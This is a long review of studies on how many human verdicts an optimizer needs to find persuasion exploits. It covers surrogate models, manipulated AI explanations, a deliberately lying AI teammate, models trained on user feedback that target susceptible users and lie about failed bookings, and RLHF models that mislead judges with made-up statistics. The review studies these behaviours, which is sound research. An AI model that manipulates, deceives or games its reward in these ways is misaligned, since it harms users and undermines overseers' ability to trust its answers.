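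As in RLHF, the optimizer first collects human verdicts and fits a surrogate to them. It then searches for messages that the surrogate scores highly and shows the best ones to people, because the surrogate may be wrong. Only the fitting and the final test use human judgments, so the number of queries depends mostly on how many verdicts are needed to fit a good enough surrogate, and much less on how many messages the search tries.

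### Substitute models in computer security

Attackers can use surrogates against image classifiers because inputs that fool one neural network often fool others. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) describes a method from Papernot and colleagues, who queried the target classifier to label a set of images, then trained a surrogate network on the labels. An attacker can inspect the surrogate completely, calculate which changes to an image will fool it, and try the same changes on the target. But attacks that rely on a surrogate alone often fail.

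Yan and colleagues therefore keep querying the target, and use a few other networks, which they call reference models, to choose the queries. At each step, their attack picks a reference model at random and calculates which small change to the image would mislead that model most. It then queries the target twice to measure how much a change in that direction helps, if at all. It updates its estimate of the best direction and alters the image accordingly. It also switches off random parts of the reference models, so that a few models can provide many different directions.

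The table compares this with Bandits-TD, an earlier attack that uses no reference models. Both attacks have access to the target's confidence scores, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

| Target classifier | Mean queries, Bandits-TD | Mean, with reference models | Median, Bandits-TD | Median, with reference models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN (CIFAR-10) | 713 | 392 | 266 | 60 |
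| PyramidNet (CIFAR-10) | 1,160 | 555 | 610 | 184 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 887 | 462 | 222 | 96 |
| SENet (ImageNet) | 1,055 | 456 | 300 | 66 |

Across all six classifiers that Yan and colleagues tested, reference models reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 and the median by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5. The attack also failed less often. Against SENet, for example, it failed on 1.9% of images instead of 6.4%. The reference models did not have to be good. For CIFAR-10 they were older network designs, and Yan and colleagues report large savings even with reference models trained on a small set of images that the target had never seen.

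The savings are limited because directions from different networks are nearly perpendicular. Each captures only a little of the right direction, though far more than a random guess does. Likewise, a surrogate too inaccurate to replace a judge can still help an optimizer choose the next query to the judge.

### Training against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the full two-stage method on people. They wanted to train an optimizer, which they call an adversary, to steer people's choices in simple games. They considered training it directly on people unfeasible because people respond slowly and the training needs too many responses.

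In the first game, a participant repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees a smiling face if the choice earns a reward. Before each choice, the optimizer assigns a reward to one square, both, or neither. Its goal is to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

The surrogate was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had trained such networks to predict a person's next choice. For the new experiment, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan fitted one to existing data from 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. The network was small, with only ten units in its recurrent layer (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

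Dezfouli and colleagues then trained the optimizer against the surrogate and tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate in simulations. One might expect a baseline of 50%, because both squares had the same number of rewards. They did not report results for a simple schedule designed by hand, so the difference of 20 percentage points from that baseline can't all be credited to the surrogate.

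In simulations, the optimizer first rewarded the target until the surrogate settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards when the surrogate was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tended to switch back to the target after choosing the other square and getting no reward. The optimizer placed a reward on the other square just after they left it, so they never saw the reward.

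The surrogate saved a very large number of human choices. To pick the best version of the optimizer, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings, evaluated each at nine stages of training, and ran 2,000 simulated games per evaluation. That is 324,000 games, not counting those used for training, or about 32 million choices if each game had 100, as in the simulations they show. If the 484 real games were equally long, the surrogate was trained on about 48,000 human choices, so this selection step alone used nearly 700 simulated choices for every real one. A method designed to use few human choices would have needed fewer than 32 million, but probably still far too many to collect from people.

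In the second game, participants saw 350 shapes. They had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90% of the shapes, and do nothing for the rare kind. The optimizer controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It spread them out but put more of them toward the end, where people in the original data made more mistakes. New participants made 11.7 errors on average with this order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

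The third game has ten rounds. In each, the participant receives 20 units of money and can invest some with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The optimizer played the partner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings. The first version began with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random, and the second version left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings.

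| Game | Human choices used for fitting | New people in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | about 48,000, from 484 people | 157 | People chose the target 70% of the time |
| Key presses | 269,500, from 770 people | 139 | 23% more errors than with a random order |
| Trust | 2,320, from 232 people | 209 for profit, 155 for fairness | Higher profit in one version, more equal earnings in the other |

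These experiments show that an optimizer can learn to influence people without practising on anyone. The first dataset already existed, so a company with records of its users' choices might need no new queries for the fitting stage. But the experiments don't give a count for persuasion exploits, because the optimizer changed rewards and timing rather than writing text. The numbers are also not minimums, because Dezfouli and colleagues did not report how well smaller datasets would have worked.

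The games also differ in what the optimizer needs from each new person. In the game with two squares, it adapted to the participant's choices, so it needed live responses throughout. In the game with key presses, it received no information about the participant. The schedule it had learned from other people worked on new participants without adjustment, as a reliable exploit would.

### Manipulated explanations

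*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied a setting closer to persuasion. Participants made yes-or-no decisions with help from an AI model. They judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a short text was biased, or whether it contained toxic language. The model gave a recommendation, with an explanation of how much each fact or word had contributed to it.

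Li and Yin fitted a separate surrogate for each task, using 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people, or 630 to 1,200 decisions per task and 4,080 in all. The surrogates correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions. Li and Yin then searched for explanations that would push the surrogate toward a chosen answer. The AI model's recommendation stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to support it. In the income task, for instance, the search favoured explanations that made people more likely to say that men earned over $50,000 and that women did not.

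They tested these explanations on 310 new people and compared their decisions with those of people who saw ordinary explanations. In the income and reoffending tasks, the manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap between the two groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend. In the biased-text task, they widened the gap in false negatives. The evidence was weaker for toxic language, where the surrogate had learned from the fewest people. Effects appeared on only some measures. Participants who saw manipulated explanations did not rate them as significantly less transparent, useful or trustworthy than others rated ordinary ones.

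An explanation that changes a decision without changing the evidence or the recommendation is close to an exploit as defined at the start. The explanations changed the decisions of people whose answers had not been used to fit the surrogate, and fitting it took at most 1,200 decisions per task. The surrogate for biased texts got about a third of its predictions wrong, yet the explanations it helped to find still worked. However, the optimizer could adjust only a short list of numbers or the weights on words in a short text, which is much less than it can vary in an essay.

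Li and Yin also used the surrogates to search for explanations that would lead people to accept the AI model's recommendation when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. These explanations made people's decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. A developer who collects verdicts to improve explanations could therefore use the same verdicts to manipulate people.

### A dishonest teammate

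Different surrogates can lead to different results even in the same experiment. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing their answers, team members divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. After that, it chose when to give a wrong answer, aiming to lower the team's score without losing too much trust.

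With 12 teams, the assistant predicted trust using a simple psychological model that counts past successes and failures. Musaffar and colleagues estimated the model's parameters for each team after the tenth round. These teams' scores fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12). With the other 13 teams, the assistant used a neural network fitted to data on how people divide their points. Their scores fell significantly (p < 0.01), and by more than with the simple model (p < 0.05).

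The neural network also predicted the division of points better, which suggests that a more accurate surrogate makes a more effective attack. But the two assistants also had slightly different goals, and one planned the whole game while the other planned only five rounds ahead. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, though only after it had done much of its damage. They were told the correct answer after every round, which people who judge AI answers usually aren't.

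### Surrogates that learned from no viewer

An optimizer could even skip the fitting stage by using a model built for another purpose. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried this with images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs until ten neural networks misclassified them, mistaking a cat for a dog, for example, and then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye, but they did not use any of the viewers' answers to make the images.

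People made more mistakes on these images than on control images with the same alterations turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of four to nine percentage points in what appears to be the same experiment. Elsayed and colleagues also showed people altered photographs of other things, such as an aeroplane, and made them choose between cat and dog. People chose the animal the alteration was designed to suggest more often than they would have by chance.

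Veerabadran and colleagues then showed 389 people two slightly altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, people picked the version favoured by the networks used to make the images 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

Even a 52% preference is more than chance, and finding it took no human queries. But confirming a preference that weak takes about 6,600 votes by the earlier formula for proving an exploit, compared with about 20 for a preference of 85.3%. The networks had also learned from photographs that people had labelled, so they did rely on human judgments, though ones made for a different purpose. Language models similarly learn from human writing before any judge rates their answers, which may give an optimizer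 a rough surrogate without any queries.

### When the search goes beyond what the surrogate knows

A surrogate is most reliable for messages like those it learned from. The optimizer searches for messages with unusually high scores, and a message can score high because people would like it or because the surrogate is wrong about it. The harder the optimizer searches, the more likely it is to find the surrogate's worst mistakes. When this happens with a reward model, its score keeps rising while real approval levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimization*.

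Suppose the optimizer generates random messages and keeps the one the surrogate scores highest. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the messages' true scores vary around the original's with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the surrogate's errors have the same standard deviation. One message in 1,000 is unlike anything in the surrogate's training data. The surrogate scores such a message 3 points above the original, but judges would put it 1 point below. The table shows how often the chosen message would beat the original.

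| Messages tried | Win rate the surrogate predicts | Win rate with real judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 27% |

A search over ten messages almost never includes a strange one, so it finds a modest real improvement, while a search over 10,000 almost always includes one. Without the strange messages, the 10,000-message search would produce a win rate of about 69%. Ordinary random errors therefore make the optimizer overestimate its results, but further searching becomes harmful only when there are large errors on unfamiliar messages.

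Measured gaps between surrogates and people vary widely. In the game with two squares, the optimizer raised the target's share of choices 26 percentage points above an even split in simulations and 20 points with people, so about three quarters of the effect carried over. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the original data. With the subtly altered images, the effect was 35 points on an unfamiliar network but only 2 on people.

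Fitting the surrogate to the wrong kind of judge can remove most of the benefit. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an optimizer against a surrogate of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. That optimizer got the Q-learning algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the surrogate of human players to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The optimizer trained on the human surrogate got the Q-learning surrogate to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

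Developers can limit over-optimization by keeping the search close to familiar messages, as RLHF does with its penalty for straying far from the starting model. Dezfouli and colleagues instead kept their surrogates small, to reduce wild predictions about situations missing from the data. Neither approach removes the problem completely, and a penalty also prevents the optimizer from finding unusual messages that people would actually prefer.

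Fresh human verdicts correct the surrogate's errors on the messages the search selects. Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing the result of a search on people, adding their responses to the data, refitting the surrogate and searching again. They expect this to work in many cases but have not proved it. In the example above, a few dozen judges would show that the strange message loses. After refitting, the search would no longer choose messages of that kind, though it might find another kind that the surrogate overrates. Each round uses more queries, but choosing them to improve the surrogate can keep their number down.

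Even so, testing only the styles the surrogate ranks highest takes far fewer votes than testing them all. In the earlier example of 1,000 styles at 263 votes each, testing the surrogate's top 20 would take about 5,300 votes instead of 263,000, plus those used to fit the surrogate. The top 20 should differ from each other, or they may all depend on the same mistake.

Fresh verdicts correct only the surrogate's errors in predicting what judges will decide. Like the clinicians' votes, they measure any preference judges have for length more precisely but don't remove it. The corrections that stop an AI model from exploiting its reward model can therefore make it better at exploiting people.

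### When the simulation is what costs queries

*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in economics. A sender, such as a seller, wants a receiver to buy a product but doesn't know exactly what the receiver already believes about its quality. Before choosing a sales policy, the sender can ask a fixed number of questions to an oracle that simulates the receiver. Each question describes a policy and a message, and the oracle answers whether the receiver would buy.

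For example, suppose a buyer will buy a product if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller recommends every good product and some bad ones, and the buyer knows how often. If the buyer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the product is good, the seller can recommend up to three sevenths of the bad ones, because a recommendation then raises that chance to exactly 50%. The buyer then buys 60% of the time. A more sceptical buyer, who starts at 20%, would never buy under that policy. With this buyer, the seller can recommend only a quarter of the bad products and makes a sale 40% of the time. The seller can learn which buyer it is facing from one query about the bolder policy.

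Harris and colleagues show that receivers can be ranked by how easy they are to convince, and that the sender learns from each query whether the receiver is above or below some point in the ranking. The sender can therefore narrow down the receiver's type by binary search. Harris and colleagues also give an efficient method for choosing the queries that lead to the most sales, which may not be the ones that split the receivers evenly.

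The oracle in the paper's main model is always right, so over-optimization can't occur, though the paper also extends the results to an oracle that makes errors. The receiver knows the seller's policy and reasons correctly about it, so the model covers persuasion that exploits the receiver's beliefs but not biases such as a preference for length.

The budget in their theory also differs from the query complexity used here when the oracle is an AI model that imitates customers. Each query then uses only computation, and the budget excludes the human judgments that went into building the model. If the oracle is a focus group, each query is a human judgment and the two counts are the same.

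## How far does generalization lower the number?

Many of the counts so far are for an optimizer that starts with little idea of what judges like. A language model can need fewer queries for three reasons. *Prior knowledge* from a great deal of human writing makes the first strategies it tries better than random ones. *Sharing* means that a verdict on one topic counts as evidence about others, so it can change how the model writes on every topic. *Choice* means asking judges the questions whose answers are hardest to predict.

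### Prior knowledge

Suppose one in a million possible strategies works, and a single verdict is enough to test each one. An optimizer that tries strategies at random needs a million trials on average, because the average is one divided by the share that works. If a language model proposes the strategies and one in ten of its proposals works, the average is ten. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the optimizer needs about 3 million random strategies or 29 of the model's proposals.

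Prior knowledge reduces the number of trials by a factor of 100,000 here, although it supplies only about 17 bits. The saving is large because testing strategies one at a time wastes almost every query, as in the submarine game. Prior knowledge saves much less when the optimizer can split the candidates evenly with each query. The table shows both cases for noisy judges, who favour a working strategy 60% of the time. The middle column uses the coin-puzzle formula and gives only orders of magnitude, and the last column gives theoretical minimums.

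| Share of strategies that work | Comparisons, one strategy at a time | Comparisons, even splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 340 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 115 |

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but there is evidence that models can propose manipulative strategies without any feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 540 scenarios in which a customer asks a company's AI assistant to help choose between two options. They recorded which option each of 15 models recommended, then added a hidden instruction to get the customer to take the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended that instead and gave the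 customer's lack of money as a reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial strain to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most about 2% of replies. The nine open models pushed it in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without the instruction.

These strategies required no new human verdicts, though developers had probably used human preferences to train the models. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test the replies on people. They cite an experiment with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it manipulated. The share of proposals that work could therefore be far below one in ten, and an optimizer would still need verdicts to find the ones that do.

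### Sharing

Suppose 60% of verdicts favour long answers on each of 50 topics. An optimizer that tests each topic separately, and stops when one style leads by 12 votes, needs about 60 verdicts per topic, or 3,000 in all. If it treats the preference as the same on every topic, it needs only about 60 in all. But if judges disliked long answers on five of the topics, it would probably get those five wrong.

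*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes sharing mathematically. It represents every possible answer as a point in a network. Some links join answers that a judge has compared, and others join answers whose scores tend to go together, for instance because the pretrained model represents them as similar. To estimate how much better one answer is than another, a reward model in effect follows a path between them. The path might go from the first answer to a similar one, across a human comparison, and then through another similar answer to the second. Each link adds uncertainty, measured as the variance of the estimated difference.

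How fast this uncertainty falls depends on how varied the answers are. For one highly varied kind of domain, Qiu and colleagues prove that with $|D|$ comparisons the average uncertainty is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{|D|^{\alpha}}$$

ignoring logarithms, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is one half, four times as many comparisons halve this limit. In less varied domains, the limit can fall as slowly as $1/\log|D|$, so halving it might take 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. Paths there are short to begin with, and extra comparisons rarely make them much shorter.

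The formulas leave out constants, so they don't give the number of judgments needed to find an exploit. They do help explain why some exploits carry over to new topics and others don't. A reward model can generalize from long answers about vaccines to long answers about tax law, but it may not be able to generalize from a phrase that only works in one context.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a way to learn about more answers from the same number of verdicts. They had a model write answers that begin with the same text and then branch, so that a verdict on two branches also provides evidence about other answers with the same beginning. With about 20,000 comparisons in each dataset, models trained on the branching answers beat models trained on separately written ones 65% of the time. GPT-4 replaced human judges in both training and evaluation.

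### Choice

If an optimizer can estimate where its surrogate's predictions are uncertain, it can save its human queries for those cases. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of doing this. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 candidate answers, and the optimizer picked two for a simulated judge to compare. The usual method picks the pair at random. A method called *infomax* picks the pair whose result is most uncertain. *Double Thompson sampling* draws two versions of the surrogate that are both plausible given the data, and picks the answer each one scores highest.

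Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest queries to reach high performance. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste queries on answers already known to be bad, while double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. This focus would also suit a search for exploits, which doesn't require measuring exactly how bad the failures are.

The language model stayed the same in those experiments. In the Google DeepMind report *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also updated the language model as verdicts came in. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200,000 prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and science. Their method repeats four steps.

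1. The language model writes 16 candidate answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 small neural networks attached to the reward model predicts the judge's choice for all 120 possible pairs. The judge receives the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
4. The reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the language model toward those with higher scores. It also trains on another 64 prompts using the reward model's scores alone.

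The method looks for disagreement among the networks, not for an average prediction near 50%. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that the judge will choose answer A, the verdict gives no information about which networks are right. If 50 networks predict 90% and the other 50 predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the verdict gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

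Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a number of batches. The training signal for an answer is normally its predicted chance of winning minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, Asghari and colleagues' method matched the win rate that standard RLHF reached with 200,000. Only part of this reduction comes from choosing better questions. The standard method compared only answers from the starting model, while the new one had updated its language model about 300 times by then and was comparing much better answers. Continual updates with randomly chosen pairs did better than the standard method but worse than the full one.

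The judge in these experiments was also a reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It made random errors, but unlike a human judge, it didn't get tired, change its preferences or notice repeated tricks. It also measured the final win rates, so answers that exploited its flaws would have counted as improvements.

Asghari and colleagues project that one million choices with their method would match a billion with the standard one, a thousandfold reduction. They get this number by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. They collected 200,000 choices, one for each training prompt, so the curve for the standard method has to hold for 5,000 times that many. A small error in its slope would change the projection considerably.

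Their goal was to write answers that judges prefer in general, so it is an inference that finding exploits would take a tenth as many judgments. The inference is most plausible for common features such as length, which the reward model can learn from almost any pair. If only one answer in 1,000 contains a feature, a set of 16 candidates will include it less than 2% of the time. Choosing the best pair can't help when no candidate has the feature.

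The savings also don't simply multiply. In the last row of the earlier table, testing one strategy at a time takes about 1,000 comparisons. Testing 50 topics separately would take 50,000, which complete sharing reduces to 1,000. Another tenfold saving from choice would leave 100, but that is about the theoretical minimum with perfectly even splits, and a practical method is unlikely to get that close.

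### One bit per episode

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one attempt at a task, followed by a reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that an episode provides roughly one bit of information, even if the model writes thousands of words. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so training provided about 320,000 bits. It is puzzling that so little information can change a model so much.

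If training provides as few bits as this estimate suggests, a model shouldn't need much room to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by leaving a language model's 8 billion parameters unchanged and training only an add-on with 3 million. This worked as well as training all the parameters. The result shows that the model needed little capacity to learn from the rewards, but not how many bits it learned, because 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits. The experiment also involved no human judgments, because the rewards were for correct answers to maths problems.

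Learning from text provides much more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 can store about 3 bits per token of its training text. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text correspond to 30,000 bits, while a reinforcement learning episode of the same length provides about one bit.

According to one account, reinforcement learning works anyway because the model already succeeds on some of its attempts. Like any yes-or-no answer, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information when the result is predictable, so rewards teach a model very little about tasks it almost always fails. Once training on text has raised the pass rate to one in ten, each attempt provides 0.47 bits on average. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it fits the example of prior knowledge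 above.

Similarly, to learn directly from preference comparisons whether a feature wins approval, the optimizer needs pairs in which only one answer has the feature. If one answer in ten has it, 18% of random pairs meet this condition, but if one in a million has it, only two pairs in a million do.

A more speculative explanation is that rewards provide few bits, but very relevant ones. Most of what a model learns from text helps it predict the next word and has little to do with any particular task, while a reward depends only on whether the model succeeded. If the model already has most of the skills it needs, a small correction can be enough. Supporters point out that training on rewards tends to work better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives it a signal for every word. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

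The two accounts are compatible, and together they partly explain the puzzle. One bit is enough to switch a bilingual model from English to French, which changes every word it writes. Choosing among 1,000 habits a model already has takes about ten bits, while learning French from rewards alone would take far more.

In RLHF, a reward model scores the episodes, so an episode often doesn't require a query to a human judge. The number of bits per episode therefore mainly affects how much computation training needs. The number of human judgments needed depends on how much information each one carries.

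### Targeting a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can find a strategy that works on only a small minority of users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot described problems such as gambling or drinking. Another language model rated each reply from the user's point of view. *Susceptible* users highly rated replies that encouraged the habit, and the others preferred replies that discouraged it.

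In each round, Williams and colleagues retrained the model using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. When all users were susceptible, the model began to encourage harmful habits within a few rounds. When only 2% were susceptible, it learned to encourage the same habits in those users while still giving appropriate advice to the rest.

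The model received notes about each user that described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it could also learn from a less obvious clue. In another test, half of the users were susceptible, and the only sign was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to target them even faster.

The therapy conversations used up to 76,800 ratings, because Williams and colleagues prepared that many starting situations, never reused one and collected one rating for each. Learning the behaviour probably took far fewer. Most runs sampled 160 situations per environment in each round. If this means 160 for each of the 12 problems that users described, five rounds used about 9,600 ratings. When 2% of users were susceptible, about 190 of those ratings came from them.

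How Williams and colleagues selected examples may explain why so few were enough. Of 160 conversations, about three would involve susceptible users, and ten would become good examples. If the researchers selected from all users together and those three conversations received top ratings, the three would make up almost a third of the good examples.

The strategies also carried over to new situations without further feedback. Models behaved harmfully on problems left out of training, and sometimes in completely different settings. One model trained to give advice about risky activities also lied to users about whether their bookings had succeeded.

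Williams and colleagues tried two main ways to prevent this. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking. In the therapy setting, it learned to give clearly harmful replies even though the filter had left mostly borderline ones in the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

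The repeated training in these experiments resembles real practice. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers retrain many models on successive batches of user feedback, and that disclosures, including one by OpenAI, have linked learning from such feedback to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

But the simulated users were probably much easier to learn from than real people. For the overspending problem, the researchers specified in the rating instructions that susceptible users wanted the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend", so training found a weakness that had been deliberately built in. Real people would give less consistent ratings, and a weak preference takes more verdicts to detect when only a small minority has it. If it takes 66 verdicts from susceptible people to confirm a preference, and they are 2% of users, the optimizer needs about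 3,300 verdicts in total.

Paid judges are also harder to target individually. Williams and colleagues observe that a model usually has no information about which paid judge will read its answer, so it can learn only strategies that work on average.

### Better answers or exploits?

These savings may not apply to exploits, because what generalizes may mostly be ordinary quality. Correct facts and clear explanations help on almost every topic, and judges tend to reward them. If an optimizer learns to provide them, approval and correctness rise together, so it has not found an exploit. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the model trained with standard RLHF gave a long, confused and wrong solution to a maths problem, while the model trained with their method gave a shorter, correct one. They chose the example themselves, but it shows how a method that needs fewer verdicts can produce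 better answers.

The length experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest the result depends on the task, because length explained much less of the gain on technical questions than on open-ended ones. Win rates alone can't show whether a gain comes from quality or exploits, so a researcher has to hold correctness fixed, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

The balance may also shift during training. Stronger effects take fewer comparisons to learn, so if judges care more about quality than about length, an optimizer will probably improve quality first. Once most answers are correct, quality has less room to improve, and exploits may account for more of the remaining differences in approval. This is speculation, but if it is right, results from early in training underestimate the problem.

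Another objection is that a strategy that works on average may fail with wary judges. Suppose a style wins 65% of comparisons with four fifths of judges, but only 30% with the wary fifth. Its average win rate is 58%, so an optimizer that can't tell the judges apart will adopt it. If the optimizer can recognise the wary judges and use its original style with them, it wins 50% of those comparisons and its average rises to 62%. Models did something similar with simulated users in experiments by Williams and colleagues, but recognising wary judges is much harder when the judges are anonymous and paid.

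If a developer then replaces all the judges with wary ones, the style will lose 70% of comparisons. The optimizer can't learn this from the original judges' verdicts, however well they generalize to new topics, so it will need verdicts from the wary judges.

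## How many judgments have studies on real people used, and what did they gain?

Query complexity depends on how many human verdicts the optimizer used before the final test, though reports of persuasion experiments usually emphasise how many people took part in the test itself. In experiments on real people, optimizers used between zero and about 56,000 verdicts. It is often easier to count these verdicts than to tell whether the optimizer found an exploit or just learned to argue better.

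### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks, then tested whether people could tell the models' correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

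Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on 8,525 human ratings of answers and arguments, and the other on 38,716 preference comparisons collected on Chatbot Arena. The programming reward used no human verdicts. Their pilot study had found that people check a program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

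The judges in the final test were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

| Reward in training | Human verdicts used | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before training | After training |
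|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 8,525 | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 38,716 | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 0 | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases, so the models had learned exploits. These exploits worked on newly recruited judges. With the first reward, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

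The trained reading model's arguments included made-up statistics and quotations that seemed relevant, and they consistently supported one answer, while the starting model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled programs. Judges struggled to follow them and had to depend on their own tests, but wrong programs often passed every test.

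The programming result shows that an optimizer can use far fewer human judgments if it knows how its judges work. The pilot study found one fact about how people check code, and a reward based on that fact replaced thousands of human verdicts. This two-test reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for giving the true answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than in the main experiments. In the reading task, the reward did not favour good arguments, so the explanations were unconvincing and often left judges unsure. These results suggest that the flawed rewards in the main experiments, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading behaviour.

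### A disputed result

The reading results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received a passage cut to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

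They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models and a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Chandna and colleagues say there was no reward hacking even then, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But an exploit only has to raise approval without raising correctness, so a model that earned more reward while still guessing could have found one.

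Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argue that many developers have to shorten texts, and that a reward model without the passage imitates judges who have no time to check a long article. These restrictions may be realistic for some developers, but their original paper mentions neither.

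The two sets of results are compatible. A model that can't work out the right answer can gain approval only by sounding right, but if it can work out the answer, it may gain more by being right. So 8,525 ratings can be enough to produce an exploit when the reward doesn't depend on correctness, but the reading experiments don't show that this many would be enough when it does. However, correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded the true answer. If that run also used shortened passages, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, which complicates this explanation.

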